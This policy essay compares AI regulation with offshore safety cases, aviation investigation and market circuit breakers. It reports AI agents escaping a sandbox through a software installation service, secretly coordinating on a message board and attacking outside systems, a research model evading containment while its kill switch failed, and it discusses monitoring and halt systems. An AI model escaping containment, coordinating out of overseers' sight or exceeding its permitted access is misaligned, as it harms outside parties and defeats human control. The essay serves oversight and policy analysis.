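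In 1974, Britain adopted a general duty for employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer on trial has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Britain later went further in the North Sea, requiring oil companies to argue in advance, in a safety case, that each installation was safe enough to operate.

### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas condensate leaked and exploded. The platform's fire walls could hold back burning oil but not an explosion, because engineers had designed the platform for oil and the operator had added gas processing later. The disaster killed 167 people.

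Until then, inspectors had enforced the same rigid regulations on every installation, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that each operator instead identify the hazards of its own platform and show how it controlled them. He also wanted a different regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), to judge the result.

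The new regulations took effect in 1993. After November 1995 it was unlawful to operate an installation unless HSE had accepted its safety case (HSE, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, 1995). The operator had to show that it managed safety adequately and that it had cut, or would cut, the risk of major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable.

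By March 1995 HSE had raised 13 objections that operators had to resolve before it would accept their safety cases, and 575 more that might have prevented acceptance. One operator replaced six mooring lines. The owner of a drilling rig could not show that the risks to its crew were tolerable, so it withdrew its case and stopped offering the rig in Britain. *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996), an article by an HSE official, reports that HSE had accepted 225 cases and refused none. HSE accepted many of these only after operators had committed to major improvements, so the lack of refusals does not necessarily mean that it was a rubber stamp.

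### A small safety case for AI

Suppose a developer wants to run hacking tests on a new model with its filters switched off, as OpenAI did. A very small safety case might look like this:

| Part | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | No agent in these tests will act on a computer outside the company. |
| Argument | Agents can reach the outside world only through the software installation service, which fetches only approved software. |
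| Evidence | A map of the network shows no other route. Testers made 300 attempts to break out through the service, and all of them failed. |
| Recorded doubt | The service may contain a flaw that the testers did not find. |
| Answer to the doubt | A separate filter blocks any other traffic leaving the network, and it has passed its own tests. |

Safety engineers call a doubt that could defeat the argument a "defeater". The developer has to answer it or openly accept the risk.

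Setting out the case like this makes its weak points easier to find. If each attempt to break out had a 1% chance of success, all 300 would still fail about 5% of the time (0.99^300). The tests therefore suggest a success rate below about 1%. But at a rate of 1%, about 12 of 1,200 agents would get out if each made one attempt.

The safety case also rests on the unstated assumption that each agent works alone, but OpenAI's agents did not. Safety cases often miss failures this way, because their writers find an assumption so obvious that they never think to write it down.

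The method has three defences against such assumptions, though none is certain to work:

- **Independent challenge.** Someone outside the project asks what would have to be true for each step to hold. Harbottle (2025), in *Making the case for safety in the face of ambiguity*, suggests asking building engineers "What might we have missed?" and where they are making assumptions. A challenger could have asked whether 300 separate attempts reveal anything about 1,200 agents running at once, without having to predict a message board.
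- **Stated limits of use.** The developer might specify that its case covers one named model and at most 50 agents, for 30 days. A test with 1,200 agents would then need a new case, even if nobody could explain why the larger number was dangerous.
- **Review after a surprise.** An event that contradicts the argument suspends the case. When OpenAI's responders found agents exchanging messages in June, the tests would have had to stop until someone had rewritten the argument and an independent reviewer had accepted it.

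Limits of use are probably the most valuable of these for unforeseen failures, because they don't require anyone to imagine the failure. They are also the least convenient, since a developer that changes its models every few weeks would keep reaching them.

### Boeing's assumption about pilots

In engineering for aircraft and other critical systems, the safety case comes at the end of a longer process. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) divides that process into eight steps. Engineers first describe the system's surroundings, decide what it should do and look for hazards. They then set safety requirements and check that these deal with every hazard. Next, they specify the system and check that it meets the requirements. In the safety case, they argue that all of this work was enough.

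Bloomfield and Rushby report that the mistakes behind modern aircraft accidents were made when engineers decided what the system had to withstand, and that no accident has come from a failure to build what the safety requirements called for. They describe the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a typical but egregious example.

Boeing relied on one sensor because it assumed that pilots would correct a false nose-down command within about four seconds. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the nose movement alone, without simulating the underlying sensor failure, which also set off several other cockpit warnings.

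Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. Congressional investigators concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld this from the Federal Aviation Administration, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

If a safety case had listed "pilots will respond within four seconds" as a separate claim, Boeing would have needed evidence for that claim and would have found it hard to leave out the 2012 test honestly. But Boeing could still have withheld the test, so a regulator also needs access to the company's raw results.

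### When the case becomes paperwork

The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Investigators concluded that leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe.

BAE Systems drew up the Nimrod's safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). BAE left about 40% of the hazards it had identified marked "open", and QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE's reports. According to the Review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the exercise became a matter of ticking boxes.

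The Review's conclusion gives reasons both for and against relying on safety cases. A careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident, but the careless one was probably worse than none because it gave officials a reason to stop looking for risks.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases are inherently prone to confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this among her main criticisms. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and written mostly by the organisation that runs the equipment. A new name alone would not do much. Paying a separate team to argue that the system is dangerous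 seems more promising, provided that the team's objections go to whoever makes the decision.

### The record offshore

HSE compared the risks on 13 offshore installations before and after planned improvements. Expected deaths fell from four a year to about 1.2, a drop of 70%, and three older platforms accounted for 82% of that drop. These figures were predictions by operators and their contractors. HSE warned that new technology, other laws and commercial decisions had probably contributed to the drop.

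Leaks of oil and gas, which can lead to explosions, later became less common. In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp found that leaks fell by about 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2011, or about 40% over the whole period, after allowing for the age, type and location of installations. They partly credit the safety-case regulations, but their data begin after the regulations took effect, so they could not compare leaks before and after. The trend was also no longer statistically significant once they included the price of oil. Their year-by-year estimates are nearly flat until 2004, which makes it harder to credit regulations that had been fully in force since 1995.

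Leveson points to "much higher accident rates" in some industries that use safety cases, including offshore oil. Peter Wilkinson, a safety consultant, challenged this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. A comparison between industries is weak evidence, because oil drilling would be more dangerous than most work under any rules. A UK Government review of the 2015 version of the regulations concluded that they were still the most effective way to control major hazards offshore, but it relied on surveys and workshops rather than a controlled comparison.

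Habli, Alexander and Hawkins develop safety-case methods themselves, yet in *Safety Cases* (2020) they call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor and describe reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. No company will build the same expensive system twice to compare two methods. They say a fair test would compare safety cases with other uses of the same money. Offshore safety cases had cost more than £1 billion by the end of 1995.

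Offshore managers generally supported the regime, though some complained about the amount of paperwork. One told HSE's researchers that the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles". More than a fifth of the workers surveyed thought that HSE wrote the safety cases, so not everyone on the platforms understood that companies had to prove their own safety.

### Who can reject an AI developer's argument

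Bloomfield and Rushby found that the company and national AI safety frameworks they examined relied on weak evidence, such as red-teaming, and on adjusting a model when it misbehaved. None mentioned adding a separate, well-tested safeguard to make up for a model that nobody can fully check.

OpenAI has since gone further. In "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), it announced that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The earlier review matters because unreleased models can also do harm, as the Hugging Face breach showed. But OpenAI still judges its own safety cases, whereas in the offshore oil industry the power to reject a case belonged to someone who did not profit from the oil.

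California's SB 53 makes companies' own frameworks binding. Ziosi and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify", because companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims about those practices. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that the law has no advance approval system. A modest framework is enough to comply, and companies have a reason to promise less, since a specific promise is easier to break than a vague one.

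The EU Code of Practice comes closer to a safety case. A company that signs it must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each new model, explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. Those conditions resemble a stated limit of use. The company can release the model without waiting for approval, but the Commission can later investigate and restrict it.

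Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Auditors might catch a failure before it happens if they can question the assumptions in a developer's framework. If they check only whether the developer followed its framework, they will pass a poor one. Even a good yearly audit will miss many changes at a company that releases models every few months. The Nimrod case also shows that independent advisers add nothing if they don't read the documents they are supposed to review.

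| Arrangement | Who can reject the argument | On what grounds | Can the company go ahead first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore safety case | HSE | The operator has not shown that risks are as low as reasonably practicable | No |
| SB 53 framework | A court, if the attorney general sues | The company did not publish or follow its framework, or made false statements | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | The Commission | The company has not met the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce risks | Yes, but the Commission can later restrict the model |
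| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI | Its own standards | No, under company policy |
| Illinois audit | An auditor can criticise it but not block a model | Failings that the audit finds | Yes |

### Approval before release

American drug law also once let companies sell new drugs without testing their safety. In 1937, more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine whose maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent without safety testing. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. In 1938, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling new drugs.

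Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use "approval regulation" for a system that combines compulsory testing with a government veto based on the results. Companies test more under such a system because the regulator's standard is usually higher than their own. A company with other products in development also has a reason to behave well, since it will need the regulator's approval again. For AI, a further argument for requiring approval before release is that a veto may be useless once a model's weights are public.

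Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless think that frontier AI fits this approach badly at present. A drug is a particular molecule that stays the same after approval. Developers and their customers keep changing AI models by training them further or connecting them to new tools, so a regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product. Drug regulators can also see most of the testing that matters, whereas an AI developer may test a model without telling anyone.

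Their objection about uncertainty matters most for unforeseen failures. Drug regulators know to look for harms such as liver damage, and they can estimate how often these occur from trials with many patients. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for AI. Testers tend to examine scenarios that people have already imagined. Financial regulators did the same before 2008, when their stress tests of the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model that passed every test would have the government's approval even in situations the tests had never covered.

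Monitoring after approval should catch some of what the tests miss, but even the FDA struggles with this. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to carry out further studies.

They don't regard any of these obstacles as permanent. Drug approval took most of a century to develop, and they expect better testing methods and lighter forms of AI regulation to provide useful experience. They acknowledge that this gradual approach could go badly wrong if an early lesson is a catastrophe.

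Approval could begin sooner if a law first required an accepted safety case only for dangerous internal tests. Offshore, HSE approved the operation of one installation in a known place. A developer's hacking tests are similar, because the developer chooses the network, the number of agents and the safeguards. A safety case for public release is much harder to write because, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, the maker of a general-purpose model usually can't know where other people will use it. A rule for internal tests would have applied to OpenAI in July, whereas one covering only public releases would not have covered the research model.

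### Is a general duty too vague to enforce?

A developer could reasonably complain that "keep the risk acceptably low" gives it little guidance, but British courts have interpreted similar wording for decades. In 1949 the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In 2005 a court fined the gas company Transco £15 million under the general duty, after an explosion killed a family of four in Scotland.

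These judgments show that courts can punish a breach of a general duty, but in the Transco case the court acted only after people had died. Before an accident, it is harder to say what the duty requires. HSE and the offshore industry were still arguing in 1995 about how much numerical risk assessment was "suitable and sufficient". Judges also look to established good practice, which AI developers have had only a few years to build up.

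Foreseeability adds another difficulty, because companies normally have to deal only with hazards they could reasonably foresee. Harbottle uses the Grenfell Tower fire to show that whether a hazard was foreseeable can depend on how it is described. The hazard could be described as a catastrophic fire in a tall block of flats, or as a kitchen fire that spread to the external cladding. Similarly, an AI developer can foresee that agents might attack an outside company without foreseeing that they would organise the attack through a software installation service. A general duty is much more useful if the law describes the harm to prevent without specifying how it might happen.

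The usual defence of general duties is that a detailed list of safeguards will be out of date by the time it takes effect. The July breach supports this. A legislature listing safeguards for hacking tests in early 2026 would almost certainly have required a sandbox. OpenAI had one, so an inspector could have marked that requirement as met on the day the agents got out.

Detailed rules can still be useful alongside general duties and safety cases. Habli and colleagues mention a rival school of thought that would focus on strict, detailed standards for each industry. Aviation relies heavily on such standards and has an excellent safety record. Britain supplemented offshore safety cases with specific regulations on fire, explosion and emergency response, although some managers feared a return to the old rulebook. AI law could likewise combine a few fixed minimum safeguards with a general duty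 to deal with everything else.

Officials could also enforce much of a general duty without agreeing on how safe is safe enough. They could reject a safety case because an important claim has no evidence, a recorded doubt has no answer, or events have contradicted an assumption. An official who knew about the message board could have used the last ground to stop OpenAI from resuming its tests on 7 July. A company can learn to satisfy such checks with tidy paperwork, as the Nimrod's safety case showed, so officials would also need the skill and access to test some of the company's claims directly.

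## Emergency powers, investigation and revision of the rules

Safety case reviews are meant to prevent accidents. After an unforeseen failure, officials have to stop any continuing damage, find out why the failure happened and change the rules that failed to prevent it. SB 53 helps very little with these tasks. It provides for fines but gives no official the power to stop a model, it creates no accident investigator, and only the legislature can change its definitions.

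### Halting a market without knowing why it fell

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%. The next year, US exchanges adopted rules that suspend all trading when the market falls by a set amount. Under the current version, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

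Stock market circuit breakers halt trading when prices fall by a set amount, whether or not anyone can explain the fall. Regulators approved these thresholds in 2012 with the 2010 "flash crash" in mind, when the Dow dropped about 9% and recovered most of the loss within the hour. In March 2020 the same rule halted trading on four days as the pandemic drove prices down. The pauses gave investors time to read the news and decide what they wanted to pay, which is useful after almost any shock.

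The limit still has to be the right size. The first version's 250-point limit was about 12% of the Dow in 1988. Exchanges later raised it to 350 points, but share prices had risen much faster, so by October 1997 a fall of only 4.5% was enough to trigger it. On 27 October, the Dow reached that limit and trading stopped for half an hour. Less than half an hour after trading resumed, the Dow reached the next limit, 550 points, which ended the day early. It recovered more than half of the loss the following day. Exchanges switched to percentages in 1998 so that the limits would keep up with share prices. Fixed compute thresholds still lack a way to adjust to growth.

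China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% move ended trading for the day. The market reached both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when it closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

The two limits were too close together. After the halt at 5%, investors knew that a small further drop would stop trading until the next day, so they hurried to sell as soon as trading resumed. The regulator called this a "magnet effect". The 5% limit was also within the market's normal range, since Chinese shares had moved by that much on many days in 2015. The rule probably didn't cause all of the selling, because investors were already worried about a weakening currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

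An AI law could copy the useful part of these rules by automatically stopping a test when, for example, an agent contacts an outside computer without permission or monitoring of the agent fails. But the law could also recreate the magnet effect. If a government promised to freeze all frontier training once the industry had reported ten breakouts, a developer that knew of nine would have reason to rush its next training run and to avoid reporting a tenth. Stopping only the run that went wrong gives developers less reason to do either.

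### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in the months after the Hugging Face breach. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). That pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning, and OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

The other pause followed an escape on 20 September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed*, a research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, so the model kept working for another two and a half hours until someone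 ended the run manually.

OpenAI responded by suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It planned to resume after checking its fixes and testing them further. It also decided to start a new training run instead of continuing to train the model that had escaped.

OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central halt system that connects to every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. With this system, if staff had decided to intervene when they acknowledged the September alert, the run would have ended less than 19 minutes after the escape, rather than about 168 minutes after it.

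Control Room also stops models if it breaks down itself. Trains have used the same principle since the nineteenth century, with air pressure holding the brakes off so that a burst pipe stops the train, whatever the cause. However, a fault in Control Room can interrupt harmless research across the company, which gives engineers an incentive to build exceptions. A regulator that required such a system should check for those exceptions.

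The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to act. In July that decision was slow, because OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' message board in June and let the run continue. A fast switch needs a rule for when to use it. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends something close to that in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Developers would write down their responses to defined scenarios beforehand and build systems that carry out those responses automatically. The scenarios are another list, but one of them could be "an agent did something we cannot explain".

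Voluntary pauses have two other weaknesses. The company decides when to restart, and outsiders may struggle to tell when it has. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the September pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, but The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on 24 October. In September, OpenAI itself argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A law could reasonably require an outsider to read this documentation.

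A company that pauses alone also loses ground to its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with other laboratories, though agreement might be difficult. Competitors who agree to slow down together may break competition law. TechSpot notes that public support for a slowdown from Altman and Anthropic's chief executive has already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. A government order that applied to every developer would remove both problems.

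### Who can order a stop

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But the power to restrict a model concerns its availability on the market. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never on the market, so a recall would not have applied to it.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that a bipartisan group introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would go further. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after making a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer would get a fast hearing at which the government had to prove its case, and the Secretary would have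 to lift the order once the risk had passed. Fines could reach $10 million for each day a developer disobeyed an order.

Anthropic circulated its own bill, under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026).

| Power | Who decides | What they must show | Difficulty after an unforeseen failure |
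|---|---|---|---|
| US stock-market halt | Nobody; it is automatic | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% | The chosen number may be wrong |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | A recall does not reach models that the developer never released |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk, in writing | Officials must predict a catastrophe from an event they don't yet understand |
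| Anthropic's circulated bill | A court | Imminent catastrophic risk | The same, and the government must persuade a judge first |
| OpenAI's Control Room | OpenAI | Nothing to outsiders | OpenAI may not recognise the danger, or may restart too soon |

The main problem with both American proposals is the standard of proof. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for catastrophic risk is about as high as California's. In early July, officials who knew everything that OpenAI's staff knew could have shown that agents had taken over an internal service and that nobody understood how they were cooperating, but not that a catastrophe was imminent, and none was. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but gathering proof about a kind of failure that nobody had seen before would take much longer.

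No emergency power would have helped during the attack, because nobody connected it to OpenAI until a week after it ended, and an official would not have known which company to order to stop. The bill also gives officials few ways to learn about a danger. It would require the outside verifiers of the largest developers, probably about five companies, to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Incident reports from everyone else would go to an under secretary with no duty to pass them on.

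### How much evidence a stop should need

Stopping a model that turns out to be harmless is expensive, and waiting can be worse. A simple calculation helps to set the standard. If a stop costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worthwhile when the chance that the danger is real exceeds *C* ÷ *L*. Suppose that halting a developer's frontier work costs $100 million a day and that the accident would cost $50 billion. (Both figures are invented.)

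| Length of stop | Cost | Chance of real danger needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $0.3 billion | 0.6% |
| 45 days | $4.5 billion | 9% |
| 90 days | $9 billion | 18% |

A three-day stop is worth ordering even on a suspicion that will nearly always prove wrong, but a 90-day stop needs much better evidence. Similarly, stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall but close for the day only after a 20% fall. The FRONTIER Act would require the same finding for a provisional order as for a final one. A better design would let officials order a stop of a few days whenever a developer cannot explain how its agents got past a control, and keep the catastrophic-risk test for longer stops.

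The calculation omits some drawbacks. If hospitals or power companies rely on a model, switching it off could cause harm, so the low standard fits unreleased models and internal tests much better than public products. Developers and officials would also take alarms less seriously after repeated false ones.

An official could also use an emergency stop to punish a company that had criticised the government, or to help its competitor. An automatic trigger leaves the least room for this, but it works only for events that somebody can specify in advance. Where judgement is needed, a court order gives the most protection. The FRONTIER Act's written findings, quick hearings and expiry dates are a sensible compromise. A three-day order would need at least written findings and an expiry date, because otherwise an official could keep issuing new orders without ever having to prove anything.

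### Finding causes without assigning blame

In July 1996 a TWA jumbo jet exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, took four years to conclude that vapour in a fuel tank had ignited. The board never determined for certain what had ignited the vapour, though a short circuit was the most likely source. But within five months of the crash it had recommended keeping the vapour in fuel tanks from becoming flammable, which would prevent an explosion whatever the source of ignition.

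The NTSB can demand documents and testimony, but it can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft. Under its rules, its investigations do not determine liability or blame. Federal law bars the use of the board's report in lawsuits for damages, but people can use the facts its investigators collected. Courts and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decide separately whether someone broke the law. Witnesses therefore have less to fear from answering honestly, and victims can still sue.

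The board relies on the companies involved for technical help because manufacturers know their own engines best. It excludes the companies' lawyers and insurers from the investigation and writes the conclusions itself. Critics have long worried that a company facing lawsuits can still steer the investigators towards an explanation that suits it.

When the NTSB sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, the department must reply within 90 days and say whether it will adopt all, part or none of it. The NTSB then grades the response publicly and keeps the recommendation open until the board is satisfied or gives up. Public grading makes a recommendation difficult for an agency to forget, but it does not guarantee speed. The FAA took 12 years to turn the fuel-tank recommendation into a rule.

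Congress could copy this body for AI. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, has already called for an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents. The closest American precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 on the NTSB's model. In 2024 the board published a thorough account of how hackers had broken into Microsoft's email service, but it had no power to demand evidence. The department dissolved it by memo in January 2025, while the board was investigating a Chinese breach of American telephone companies. An AI board would be just as easy to abolish if it were also created without a statute.

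### The voluntary investigations of 2026

In August, three outside researchers spent six days examining the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's invitation, but the terms did not allow them to assess the company's safeguards. GovAI says the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. Arnold and Llerena list many of these questions, including how difficult the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether it should have recognized the risk from earlier incidents, and which safeguards it would add before restarting. METR's researchers answered some of them, and an accident board would have been free to pursue the rest.

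Some disputes can't be settled by investigators who need a company's invitation. TechSpot reports that Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, found signs that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no evidence of damage. An investigator with legal powers could compare the website's records with OpenAI's to find out whether its agents had tried to break in.

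Voluntary access is improving. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI agrees the scope of their work, can remove confidential information and can ask for delays. These terms are much better than six days on request, but they depend on OpenAI's continued goodwill, which an unusually embarrassing accident would test.

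GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would also have to plan how to fix what went wrong, and someone would check that they did and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. EU law currently doesn't require outside investigations or the sharing of lessons. The FRONTIER Act would require reports but would not let officials demand documents, so officials would have to rely on what the developer chose to report.

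Investigators also need records to be kept long enough to use. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and the cockpit recorder, which kept only two hours of sound, recorded over the event before anyone retrieved it. Congress responded by requiring 25-hour recorders. AI failures can develop over months. The first warning signs from OpenAI's agents appeared around 26 May, 55 days before the company connected them to the breach, so a policy of deleting records after 30 days would have deleted the earliest evidence. TechSpot describes a longer delay in Australia, where an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on a government health-statistics site in June and officials heard about it only in September.

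### What the federal guidance asks for

NIST's guidance of October 2026 covers much of what an investigator would want. It defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator has set, even if no one outside the company is affected. This definition suits unforeseen failures well because it depends on a broken limit rather than a type of harm. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) points out that Anthropic's stray visa applications look much like a control incident, though nobody hacked anything.

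Hoefer explains that after an incident, the guidance asks developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write a report. They should strengthen their controls before letting the agents run again. In July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. Strengthening its controls first might have prevented the attack that followed.

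All ten practices in the guidance are voluntary, and some details haven't been worked out yet. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers and users as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the guidance's term for advanced AI.) A legislature could make the restart condition compulsory now and wait to require the rest until companies have tried it.

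As Hoefer notes, liability is again the main obstacle, because a candid report could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The NTSB's compromise would work for AI with little change. A law could keep an investigator's conclusions out of lawsuits and leave the underlying logs available to both sides.

**Sharing between governments.** What one agency learns may never reach the officials who need it. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what agencies may do with developers' assessments of their own internal use of AI. These assessments are probably the documents that matter most for national security, and they are of little use "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". The EU's AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries that sign an agreement to protect it, so American federal officials could in principle learn about an American company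 from the Commission before they learn about it from an Illinois agency.

The restrictions make sense because a detailed account of how agents got out of a laboratory also reveals the laboratory's weaknesses, and each new recipient could leak it. But a state can protect such a document by limiting its readers and still include a short list of federal officials among them.

### Who can change the rules

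Investigations improve a law only if somebody can change it. California's legislature can change any part of SB 53, but the process is slow. In July 2026, the Hugging Face breach exposed the gap in the definition of a critical safety incident, and AB 1, the bill meant to close it, was introduced in December. If AB 1 passes in 2027 as an ordinary bill, it will take effect on 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after the breach. The legislature can make a law take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote.

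The state's Department of Technology reviews the law's main definitions every year but can only recommend changes. This is better than having nobody review them, because an official recommendation gives legislators something to vote on. However, these definitions are mainly those of frontier models and their developers, so the review may not cover the list of reportable events.

The European Commission can change more by itself. It can amend the 10^25 compute threshold and the criteria for designating a model to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Parliament or the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. But the Commission can't use this power to change the Act's definition of a serious incident. If models start to fail in a way that the definition omits, it can only update guidance, such as the voluntary Code of Practice, or propose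 new legislation.

The FRONTIER Act would allow, but not require, officials to decide by regulation what an incident report must contain beyond a few basic facts. As introduced, it would also let them raise its compute threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Its sponsors presumably expected ordinary models to outgrow the threshold. If Anthropic's December disclosure about its training compute is right, the more urgent problem is that some of the best models now fall below the threshold, and officials would have no way to respond.

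| Who | What they can change | Check on the power |
|---|---|---|
| California's legislature | Everything in SB 53 | The governor's veto |
| California's Department of Technology | Nothing; it recommends new definitions | The legislature can ignore it |
| The European Commission | The compute threshold and the criteria for designation | Parliament or the member states can block a change |
| Officials under the FRONTIER Act | The contents of reports; the compute threshold, upwards only | The courts |

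### Expiry dates and signposts

An expiry date forces a legislature to reconsider a law. It suits emergency measures best, because people who write rules in the weeks after an accident know the least about it. But a useful law can lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. A 2015 American law protected companies from liability when they shared information about cyberattacks with the government and one another. It expired on 30 September 2025 and remained out of force for about six weeks because Congress was deadlocked over the federal budget.

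The EU chose a milder form of expiry for the Commission's power over thresholds. The power lasts five years and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the member states object. Automatic renewal keeps a law from lapsing through neglect, but it also makes the review easier to skip. Expiry is probably right for a power to stop models but wrong for a duty to report incidents, because an unexpected gap in reporting would hide whatever happened during it.

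A legislature can also agree in advance what evidence would lead it to revise the rules. Planners call the indicators they watch "signposts". The Environment Agency's 2012 plan for London's flood defences works this way. Officials track sea level and other indicators, and use them to set the dates for raising walls or replacing the Thames Barrier. In 2023 the agency moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, without having to reopen the argument about whether London should have flood defences.

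An AI law might include signposts like these:

| Signpost | Agreed level | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A model below the compute threshold matches covered models on agreed tests | One confirmed case | The threshold falls to 10^25 after 90 days |
| Incident reports that fit no existing category | More than 10% in a quarter | Officials must propose a new category |
| Time a developer needs to stop its agents in an unannounced drill | More than ten minutes | The developer may run fewer agents until it passes |
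| Reports in one category that officials have never used | Two years' worth | The duty to send them ends |

The row on reports that fit no category matters most for unforeseen failures, because officials can watch for a rise in such reports without knowing in advance what they will describe. To use the threshold signpost, officials would have needed information that companies usually keep secret. Anthropic volunteered it, but a law should not rely on the next developer to do the same.

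Signposts are also politically easier to agree on early. In 2025, a legislator who thought that efficient training would never matter could have accepted the threshold signpost, expecting it to have no effect. By the end of 2026, the same legislator would have known which companies it affected, which could have made agreement harder.

### Kolt's case for adaptable rules

Kolt argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that rules should be adaptable because AI changes abruptly. One model went from failing at logic and mathematics questions to answering almost all of them correctly just by being trained for longer. People also see only the abilities they test for, so a model may already be able to do things that no regulator has considered. A rule based on last year's tests can therefore be out of date without anyone realizing it.

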